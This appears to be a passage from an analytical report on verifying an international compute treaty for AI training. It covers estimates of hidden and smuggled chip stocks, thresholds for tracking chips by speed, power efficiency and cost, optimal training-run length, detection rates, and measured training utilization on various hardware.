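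The known cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

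To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to assume what share of smuggling becomes known. It uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top of the range as 60%. The evidence does not establish the true share, and Epoch AI names this as a main source of its uncertainty.

Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the report calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Trade statistics also point to large flows. Epoch AI's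 *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

None of these numbers is the size of a hidden cluster. The smugglers were evading the US government, and selling the chips inside China is legal, so a Chinese government that joined a treaty could find and declare many of the chips. The chips also went to many buyers. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The two big cases, which each involve somewhat more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, are a better guide to what one organization might collect. That is close to the upper end of the range Koopmanschap and Barten estimated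 by a different method.

### The covert project in "AI 2040"

The largest published assumption about a hidden cluster comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to slow the development of superintelligence, and it describes year by year how the agreement might go if they signed it in 2029. In the branch with a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

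The scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in the discussion of the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, this 80% interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, three times what the scenario's project has, but it doesn't account for the chance of detection. The post says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

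Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, expresses the result as the share of existing chips that the two governments could track down, which it puts at 98.5%. The remaining 1.5% is about 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of the supplement's range. This figure is better read as a cautious bound than as a forecast.

Much of the gap between these figures and Koopmanschap and Barten's comes from the size of the world's chip stock. A share of 0.25% is 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, but only about 50,000 out of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's ownership data. The supplement's full range, applied to the smaller stock, is about 20,000 to 280,000. So the scenario assumes a hidden share that would fall well within Koopmanschap and Barten's range today, but applies it to a stock about ten times as large. Epoch AI reports that the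 computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If inspectors always miss the same share, a treaty signed later starts with a larger hidden cluster.

The two estimates describe different things. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a single facility could escape notice, while the supplement estimates the total computing power a state could divert, possibly across several sites. That total is the right number for the formula only if the sites can work together on one training run.

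### Which resource limits the cluster

The formula for the coverage threshold works for any resource that a hidden cluster could run short of, not just for chips:

threshold per unit of the resource = training cap / (amount of the resource × utilization × time)

If chips are the scarce resource, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips gives the baseline threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s per chip. None of the evidence above gives the count of untracked chips that this version needs. Satellites and utilities detect heat and electricity, and the figures for untraced and smuggled chips cover fast chips that any treaty would track. The baseline's 10,000 is therefore an assumption taken from a detection limit for H100s, and a cluster of weaker chips could contain more than that and be equally hard to find.

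The detection limit fits more naturally into the formula as an amount of electricity. For a 10 MW site running for a year at 40% utilization:

10^24 / (10^7 watts × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) = 7.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt

For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt, where one GFLOP/s is 10^9 operations per second. An H100 that uses one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, delivers about 990 GFLOP/s per watt, so chips with less than a hundredth of its efficiency could reach this cap. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 790 GFLOP/s per watt, and only chips at least about 80% as efficient as an H100 could reach the cap. If the verifier assumes that a hidden site could draw 100 MW, the thresholds fall to a tenth of these values.

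The number 7.9 appears in both versions because 10,000 chips at one kilowatt each draw 10 MW. The two versions give different answers for chips that use less power. Forty thousand chips at 250 watts each also draw 10 MW. Each would need only 2.0 TFLOP/s for the cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the baseline threshold would leave them untracked.

A limit in megawatts also stays valid as chips improve, because what a satellite can detect depends on heat, while the same limit in H100-equivalents goes out of date. A data center in Omaha, described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, holds an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for its computers, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 it will hold 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, 10 MW would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold stays at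 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt, and more of the world's chips exceed it each year.

An efficiency rule would be impractical by itself because many phone processors, which are designed to save power, would pass 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt. But it can be combined with a rule on chip speed. Suppose the verifier is confident that no hidden cluster has more than 10,000 chips or draws more than 10 MW. A chip can then break the 10^24 cap within a year only if it reaches both 7.9 TFLOP/s and 7.9 GFLOP/s per watt. An old processor that runs at 10 TFLOP/s but needs 2 kW is fast enough but too inefficient. Only 5,000 would fit within the power limit, and in a year they would complete about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty could leave out any chip that fails either test, provided that hidden clusters really do stay within both limits.

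Total computing speed works differently. If a verifier estimates that a hidden cluster could have a certain number of H100-equivalents, the speed of each chip drops out of the calculation, because slower chips simply mean more of them. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization takes a combined peak speed of

10^24 / (0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7) = 7.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s

or the same 80 H100-equivalents as in the baseline case, whatever the chips are. The only remaining question is whether the hidden cluster is larger than that. The next table shows how much training each of the estimates in this section would allow in a year, if the chips could all work on one run.

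| Hidden capacity (H100-equivalents) | Where the figure comes from | Training in one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Cluster limit of Scher and colleagues | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 80 | Needed to reach a cap of 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, top of the range they cannot rule out | 1.2 × 10^27 |
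| 500,000 | Covert project in *AI 2040* | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, median for chips smuggled into China | 8.2 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, rough bound from untraced chips | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Satellites can be expected to find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A site of that size has 125 times the capacity needed to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Detection from outside could at best support a cap of about 10^26 FLOP, which 8,000 H100-equivalents would reach in a year. A longer run would need fewer but would give inspectors more time to find it. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could break even the highest published cap, 10^27 FLOP, in less than ten months.

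A treaty with one of the lower caps therefore has to keep chips from reaching hidden sites, which is the purpose of tracking them. The estimates in H100-equivalents do not determine the weakest chip that tracking should cover.

Money is the fourth possible limit, but it is a loose one under a low cap. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the H100 at about 22 GFLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, or $45,000 per chip. The Omaha data center, at $9.0 billion in total, cost about the same per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 80 H100-equivalents for a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $3.6 million, and the 8,000 for a 10^26 FLOP run about $360 million. A hidden project with $100 million could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year using chips that deliver only 0.79 GFLOP/s per dollar, less than a twenty-fifth of the H100's figure. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need 79 GFLOP/s per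 dollar, more than three times the H100's figure. A budget limit could therefore help to exclude private groups under a high cap, but it wouldn't exclude a government under any published cap.

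## How long a hidden training run could last

In the baseline case, a hidden cluster has one year to reach the cap, which is longer than commercial developers take. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, in 72 days, and outsiders believe OpenAI trained GPT-4 in about 100 days, according to Epoch AI. These developers had reason to hurry because they were competing and their hardware and methods improved every year. A treaty that slows this progress would give a violator less reason to hurry.

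### Why competing developers keep runs short

The standard explanation comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline D. An early start leaves more time for training, while a late start allows the developer to buy better chips. If the speed that a dollar buys grows at a yearly rate g, and training starts at time S, then

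training done by the deadline ∝ e^(gS) × (D − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(D − S) = 1, so the best run length is

D − S = 1/g

Delaying the start by a day loses one day of training but makes each remaining day slightly more productive. The two effects balance when 1/g years remain. The same rule applies when the goal is to reach a fixed total as soon as possible. A run that would take longer than 1/g years if it began today will finish sooner if it begins later.

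The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 35% a year means g = ln 1.35 = 0.30. Better methods and rising budgets also reward waiting, and their rates add to that of hardware. Sevilla and colleagues have corrected their results several times, most recently in May 2026:

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
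| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| The same, if developers can add new chips during the run | – | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI updated the second row in 2025 using a faster rate of progress in methods and got 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It also found that the actual training runs of 38 leading language models released since 2020 had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, so leading runs at the end of 2026 would last seven or eight months.

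The optimum is fairly flat. A developer who trains for twice the best length still gets 2/e, or 74%, of the maximum, and one who trains for three times the best length gets 41%. Extra length stops helping beyond 1/g, but much longer runs remain possible.

### Evidence against the model

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), from a mentorship program that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, tested the model against 95 past runs. The longest, in 2019, lasted six months. It exceeded only the strictest limit in the study, 5.4 months, which accounted for progress in hardware, methods and budgets together.

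The study finds most of the limits plausible, but it concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model misdescribes how developers chose their run lengths. The average run used chips two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the speed per dollar, so developers can hardly have been timing their runs to get the newest hardware. Longer runs also delivered much more computation per dollar, which suggests many developers could have gained by training longer. The study gives two reasons why the trade-off is weaker than the model assumes. New chips arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings nothing better, and chips keep their value after a run ends, so buying them late wastes less money.

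This criticism doesn't help a verifier much. If impatience kept runs short, slower progress might not lengthen them, but a patient government with a hidden cluster could ignore 1/g and train for as long as it liked.

### What slower progress changes

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies the model to the treaty of Scher and colleagues. Rahman works at MIRI and chose the growth rates after corresponding with the treaty's authors: 6% a year for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for budgets. The authors want to stop progress in hardware and algorithms altogether, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. These rates give

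g = ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03 = 0.49

so the best run length is about 740 days. With today's rates for the same three factors, Rahman gets 4.5 months. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adopts the 740 days as the time inspectors have to find a hidden run.

The rates are guesses about how well the treaty would work, and algorithms account for four-fifths of the total. The next table shows how much the result depends on these rates. Its first row uses the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that the best methods improve ninefold each year.

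| Assumed progress | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hardware trend, methods improving ninefold a year | 2.50 | 4.8 months |
| Today's hardware trend, methods improving threefold a year | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Rahman's treaty rates | 0.49 | 2.0 years |
| Rahman's rate for algorithms only | 0.41 | 2.5 years |
| Rahman's rates for hardware and budgets only | 0.09 | 11 years |

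The fourth row fits a cluster of untracked chips best. Its owner can't get faster untracked chips by waiting, because the treaty tracks every chip above the threshold. A bigger budget doesn't help either if 10,000 chips is the most anyone could hide. Only better algorithms would make a later start worthwhile, and Scher and colleagues would also prohibit the research that produces them. A hidden run can therefore usefully last longer if that prohibition works well.

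This weakens one of MIRI's arguments for its thresholds. MIRI calls the 730 days that 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP "unprecedentedly long", and two years is four times the longest run in the 2023 study. But developers chose those shorter runs while hardware and methods were improving quickly, and the treaty would end those conditions. On Rahman's figures, the best length for someone violating the treaty is about 740 days. (The closeness to 730 is a coincidence, since 730 comes from chip speeds and 740 from growth rates.) MIRI's other argument, that such a long run might be detected, is stronger, but how strong depends on the chance of discovery.

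### Hardware failures and the political horizon

Equipment failures used to be a serious obstacle to long runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, an earlier Meta model, whose engineers could not keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses Meta's more recent experience with Llama 3.1, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. The software saves its progress at intervals and resumes from the last save after a failure. If a save takes c hours, saves are t hours apart, and each of N chips fails λ times an hour, the share of time lost is

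c/t + Nλt/2

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work the cluster has to repeat. For Meta's run, the best interval between saves was about four minutes, and the loss was about 2%. A cluster of 10,000 chips with the same saving time and failure rate per chip would lose about 1.7%. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so a five-year run loses the same share as a three-month run.

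Chips that break permanently could matter more. At Meta's rate, 10,000 chips would fail about 1,750 times a year. If every failure destroyed a chip and the operator had no spares, average capacity over five years would fall to two-thirds of the original, which would raise the five-year threshold by half. That case is extreme, because Parshall estimates that 16 H100s need only one technician visit a year, about a third of the number of failures at Meta's rate, and because replacements for chips below the coverage threshold would be sold openly. The need for technicians is a greater problem for a violator than the lost capacity. At Parshall's rate, 10,000 chips need about 625 visits a year, and any technician could report the site.

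The political limit on a run's length is harder to estimate. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would leave time for a run of five or even ten years. A government that expected the treaty to collapse, or suspected its rival of cheating, would want results sooner.

### The chance of discovery

In the simplest model of discovery, inspectors find a hidden project at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that a run of T years finishes undetected is then

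e^(−hT)

With h = 0.5, a one-year run has a 61% chance of finishing and a five-year run has an 8% chance.

Discovery risk affects the best run length in the same way as progress does. If a discovered run is worth nothing, the violator's expected result is proportional to T × e^(−(g + h)T), where h is the yearly discovery risk, and the best length is 1/(g + h). With Rahman's g of 0.49 and h = 0.5, the best length is about one year, compared with about two without discovery risk. This assumes that the risk begins when training does. A violator who is already hiding the chips runs the same risk while waiting, so starting later doesn't make discovery less likely.

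The detection rate h is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining their methods is hard to estimate from public information. Parshall instead sets a target of a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden run in the United States within two years, and calculates how many random inspections that would take. A constant rate of h = 1.5 per year corresponds to this target, since the chance of finding no site in two years is then e^(−3), or about 5%.

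For a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over sites of 16 H100s, inspectors would need to make roughly 2,650 visits a year among 235,000 candidate sites. For 10^25 FLOP they would need about 24,000, close to the 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency makes each year. Smaller runs occupy fewer sites, so a random visit is less likely to find one. Parshall gives no figure for 10^24 FLOP, but two 16-H100 sites could reach it in two years, and the same method then requires about 91,000 visits a year. Ten thousand weak chips would use more space and power than those two sites and should be easier to find. Even so, random inspections alone are unlikely to bring h up to 1.5 under the lowest cap.

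Inspectors would also have tips and intelligence, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that a violator is highly unlikely to keep a hidden network secret. But that conclusion is about an operation with tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. It doesn't apply to a run that barely exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because such a run needs far fewer people.

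Uncertainty about h makes long runs more of a concern than its average value suggests. Suppose a verifier thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.0. If h were the average, 0.55, a five-year run would have a 6% chance of finishing undetected. Averaging the probabilities for the two values instead gives 31%, nearly all of it from the case where detection is poor (h = 0.1).

### Why Shavit's result does not apply to hidden chips

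Shavit's finding that a longer run on fewer chips barely helps a violator is easy to reproduce. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share b of the chips on the inspectors' list, and inspectors sample s chips in the time the run would normally take. A run that lasts k times as long needs only b/k of the chips but faces k times as many samples:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

Using fewer chips for a longer time barely changes the chance of detection. If the run uses 20% of the chips and inspectors take just over ten samples, the chance of detection is 90%. Making the run a hundred times longer, with a hundredth of the chips, lowers it only to 87%. In the discovery model, h is proportional to the number of chips, so halving the chips and doubling the time T leaves hT unchanged.

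For hidden chips, s is zero, and so is the chance that sampling finds the run. Power meters have a similar limit, because inspectors have to know where to put them. At declared sites with meters, extra time doesn't help a violator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a statistical test on meter readings catches most training disguised as other work within a day. The best disguise they found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but needed 93% more computation.

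A hidden cluster still risks discovery through its staff, suppliers and electricity use. Some of that risk grows with size. Rahman points out that a larger, faster operation has more sites and higher costs for others to notice, which could favor a smaller cluster and a longer run. But the baseline case fixes the cluster at 10,000 chips, so a longer run allows each chip to be weaker without reducing the number of chips, and each extra year adds to the risk of discovery.

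### Thresholds for different run lengths

The table varies only the run length in the baseline case. The last three columns show the chance of finishing undetected at three discovery rates.

| Run length | Threshold (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Same capacity in H100s | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32 | 507 | 320 | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| 1 year | 7.9 | 127 | 80 | 90% | 61% | 22% |
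| 2 years | 4.0 | 63 | 40 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 25 | 16 | 61% | 8% | under 0.1% |

A threshold based on the three-month training runs typical of recent commercial models would be too high for a treaty that slows progress. Chips half as fast as the threshold would go untracked and could reach the cap in six months. A two-year run is a better starting point, because it is near the best run length at Rahman's treaty rates and halves the baseline threshold to 4.0 TFLOP/s.

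A verifier can also derive the run length from the discovery rate, h. If the parties accept at most a 10% chance that a forbidden run finishes undetected, the threshold must cover every chip that could finish within ln(10)/h years. At h = 1.5, that is about 18 months, and the threshold is 5.2 TFLOP/s. At h = 0.5, it is 4.6 years, and the threshold is 1.7 TFLOP/s. At h = 0.1, it is 23 years, which may be longer than the treaty lasts, and the threshold is 0.34 TFLOP/s. The baseline's one-year run meets the 10% standard only if h is at least 2.3, which means at least a 90% chance of finding the cluster in its first year.

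## How much of a chip's rated speed training achieves

The baseline case assumes that training on hidden chips runs at 40% of their rated peak speed. Shavit assumed 100%, and Scher and colleagues assumed 50%. A higher figure lowers the coverage threshold in proportion. Developers have published enough about their large training runs to check these assumptions for data-center chips, but they rarely train large models on the slower chips that a threshold has to cover.

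### Calculating utilization from a technical report

Utilization compares the operations that training required with the operations that the chips could have performed at full speed in the same time:

utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the number of tokens measures how much text the model trained on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6 as the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

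Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, those that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links but the same 16-bit speed.

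1. Training done: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP
2. Chip-seconds: 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10^9
3. Speed achieved per chip: 3.29 × 10^24 / (9.59 × 10^9) = 343 TFLOP/s
4. Utilization: 343 / 989 = 35%

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a higher figure of 385 TFLOP/s per chip, or 38.9% of the rated speed. The figure is higher because it includes attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The factor of 6 leaves those operations out. The paper counts about 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, and using that number in the calculation gives 386 TFLOP/s. It also reports 43.7% under an older convention that includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need. The same run's utilization is therefore 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on which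 operations one counts.

Attention can account for a larger share of the operation count than it does here. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), it makes up 22% of the count for a model with about eight billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time.

To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. Developers normally leave these repeated operations out of utilization, but the draft treaty counts "total operations" without specifying whether that includes repeats. Software that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. If all eight count, a run would reach the cap after a quarter less useful training.

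### Reported figures for recent NVIDIA chips

The formula for the coverage threshold uses calendar time, so its utilization figure should account for time lost to stoppages. Most published figures leave this out. DeepSeek's report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and its total of 2.664 million is exactly that rate multiplied by the 14.8 trillion training tokens, which suggests the total was calculated from the normal running speed.

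The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, is unusually open about utilization. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s, which are at most two generations newer than the H800 and more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization was 21% in normal running but averaged 18%, because the cluster took over half an hour to get back to speed after each of 103 restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into work that the final model kept, which lowers effective utilization to about 14%. Putting Beam's parameters, tokens and total chip-time into the formula gives 13%. Even so, the run came to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the baseline cap.

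NVIDIA's tests show how fast specialists can train models on the same generation of hardware. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports speeds for DeepSeek-V3 and for Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. The engineers tuned the software for each type of chip and forced an even spread of tokens across the models' sub-networks, which real training doesn't guarantee. The reported speeds are therefore closer to a ceiling for these models than to the speed of a typical run.

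Users without that expertise achieve a smaller share of the rated speed. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes further training of two small models on Turkish legal text, using H100s in the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5. Median utilization was about 20% for the smaller model and 18.7% for the larger, even after the developers excluded time spent on saving and testing.

The table gives all results, including those for 8-bit training, as a share of the 16-bit peak. Llama 3.1 is listed for historical reference, with the range that Meta reported in 2024.

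| Model | Parameters (active) | Chips | Format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | up to 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 2,048 H800s | mostly 8-bit | 39% |
| Beam | 501 billion (23 billion) | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 18%, or about 14% with stoppages |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test | 685 billion (37 billion) | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 37% |
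| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test | 685 billion (37 billion) | 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test | 685 billion (37 billion) | 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test | 685 billion (37 billion) | 256 GB300s | 8-bit | 49–55% |
| Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA test | 235 billion (22 billion) | 256 H100s | 16-bit | 32% |
| Mecellem, larger model | 4 billion (all) | several hundred H100s | 16-bit | 19% |

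The utilization figure for the GB300 test is a range because there is disagreement about the chip's peak speed. Reflection calculates utilization using a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, while NVIDIA's rating for the closely related GB200 works out to 2,500 TFLOP/s. A treaty would need to set one official peak for each chip, because reaching the cap depends on peak speed multiplied by utilization.

### Hardware closer to the threshold

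Every chip in that table is more than a hundred times as fast as the baseline threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s. There is less evidence for other hardware, and most of it is also about chips well above the threshold.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best documented. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by a Huawei team, reports more than 50% of rated speed on 8,192 of them for a model with 135 billion parameters, all active. Training on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% on about 6,000 chips for a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Both runs presumably used 16-bit arithmetic, since Ascend chips of that generation have no 8-bit floating-point units. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) puts the peak speed in a newer Huawei system at about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, roughly a third of an H100's. Its developers had to infer that number from training logs.

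The gap between the two Huawei results is partly due to the type of model. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplication, the work that AI chips do fastest, takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. A model whose parameters are all active therefore achieves more of the chips' rated speed. Mixture-of-experts designs get better results from each operation, but the cap counts operations, so a verifier should use the higher utilization.

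Training the 718-billion-parameter model achieved 18.9% of rated speed on about 4,000 chips before Huawei's engineers improved the software, and 30.0% afterward. In the baseline case, the coverage threshold is 16.8 TFLOP/s at 18.9% and 10.6 TFLOP/s at 30.0%. A treaty based on the 18.9% figure would have left out chips rated between those two thresholds, which better software soon made fast enough to warrant coverage.

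National supercomputers with AMD and Intel chips can also train large models. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported reaching about 38% of rated speed for a model with 22 billion parameters and 32% for one with a trillion, in 16-bit arithmetic. They used Frontier, an American machine with AMD MI250X chips, and their largest test used 3,072 GPUs. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports scaling training from 384 to 12,288 Intel processor tiles with a scaling efficiency of around 90%. This means that 32 times as many processors did about 29 times as much work. Unlike utilization, scaling efficiency does not measure how close each processor came to its rated speed.

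For older NVIDIA chips, the standard reference point is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on V100s using 16-bit arithmetic. Google engineers later estimated its utilization at 21%, compared with 46% for their own PaLM model on 6,144 Google chips in 2022. Some of that difference may come from software that has improved since, so 21% may not be the limit of what a V100 can do.

A gaming card's rated speed also depends on which part of the chip is rated. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, at 35.58 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the speed of its general-purpose units. NVIDIA rates the card's matrix units at about 71 TFLOP/s when they add up results in 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. Training at 25 TFLOP/s would be 70% utilization by the first rating and 35% by the second.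 The treaty should rate each chip by the fastest units that can do training. Otherwise, a chip could fall below the threshold only because its slower units were rated.

Language models can also be trained on machines without GPUs, though the known examples are much smaller. A Japanese group used 13,824 processors of the Fugaku supercomputer to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the baseline cap. Large runs on gaming cards or ordinary processors are hard to find in the literature, since anyone with the money for 10,000 weak chips can normally buy better ones. That might no longer be true under a treaty that tracked the better chips, so the lack of published runs is weak evidence that weaker chips couldn't be used well.

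### What shorter number formats gain

The GB200 is rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and, according to *LatentMoE* (2026), at 10,000 in 4-bit. Multiplying either speed by its bit width gives a TPP of 40,000. The arithmetic format therefore has to be specified for a threshold in TFLOP/s, but not for one in TPP.

Training speeds up much less than the rating suggests. In NVIDIA's tests on 256 GB200s, moving DeepSeek-V3 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raised the speed per chip from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s, a gain of 22%. For Qwen3-235B the gain was 23%. The shorter format speeds up matrix multiplication but not everything else. If a share f of the running time doubles in speed and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

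speed-up = 1 / (1 − f/2)

A gain of 22% corresponds to f = 0.36, which fits NVIDIA's finding that matrix multiplication takes less than half the time for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3 405B, where f is about 0.7, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.54. This is only an estimate, because 8-bit numbers also take less memory and are quicker to send between chips, while converting numbers to 8-bit takes extra time.

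The threshold of 4.0 TFLOP/s in an earlier section, half the baseline, was for chips that run twice as fast in 8-bit. That now looks like the extreme case. The threshold is 6.5 TFLOP/s if 8-bit makes training 22% faster, and 5.2 TFLOP/s if the gain is 54%.

The older V100 and its successor, the A100, have no 8-bit floating-point units, so their thresholds stay at the 16-bit values. Even on the H100 generation, 8-bit training took considerable work. Zhao and colleagues explain that the chip keeps only 13 fractional bits when it adds up products, and that their method had to move partial results between units to correct the scale, which takes time. NVIDIA's newer chips make that correction in hardware.

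Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit loses little accuracy. In tests on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, DeepSeek found that 8-bit training was less than 0.25% worse. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to count 8-bit operations in full. If each 8-bit operation counted as half, a developer could do twice as much training under the cap with almost no loss of quality.

The draft doesn't define "equivalent", but its rule would presumably count a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones. A processor that trained in 32-bit arithmetic at 4.0 TFLOP/s would then reach the cap in the baseline case. Its TPP is 127, the same as that of a 16-bit chip at the threshold. So a TPP threshold matches the counting rule for numbers of 16 bits or more. It is too lenient for shorter numbers, because the rule counts every operation in full and TPP doesn't.

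Researchers are now also training in 4-bit arithmetic, which would in theory let a chip with a 16-bit speed of 2.0 TFLOP/s reach the cap. The practical gain is again likely to be much smaller than the fourfold increase in rated speed. *Format-Aware Fusion* reports its 4-bit results as a share of the 16-bit peak and notes that this figure measures effective training speed, not how fully the 4-bit units are used.

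Runs that mix formats need a combined peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes about 30 days of mixed-format training on 6,144 GPUs and uses a weighted harmonic mean. For an H100 that does half its operations in 8-bit and half in 16-bit, that gives

1 / (0.5/1,979 + 0.5/989) = 1,319 TFLOP/s

During the run itself, reported utilization rose when the combined peak fell, although the training speed had hardly changed. A verifier can't use a utilization figure without knowing the peak used to calculate it. DeepSeek-V3's 39% becomes 19% if the denominator is the H800's 8-bit peak, and multiplying that peak by 39% would overestimate the training speed by a factor of two.

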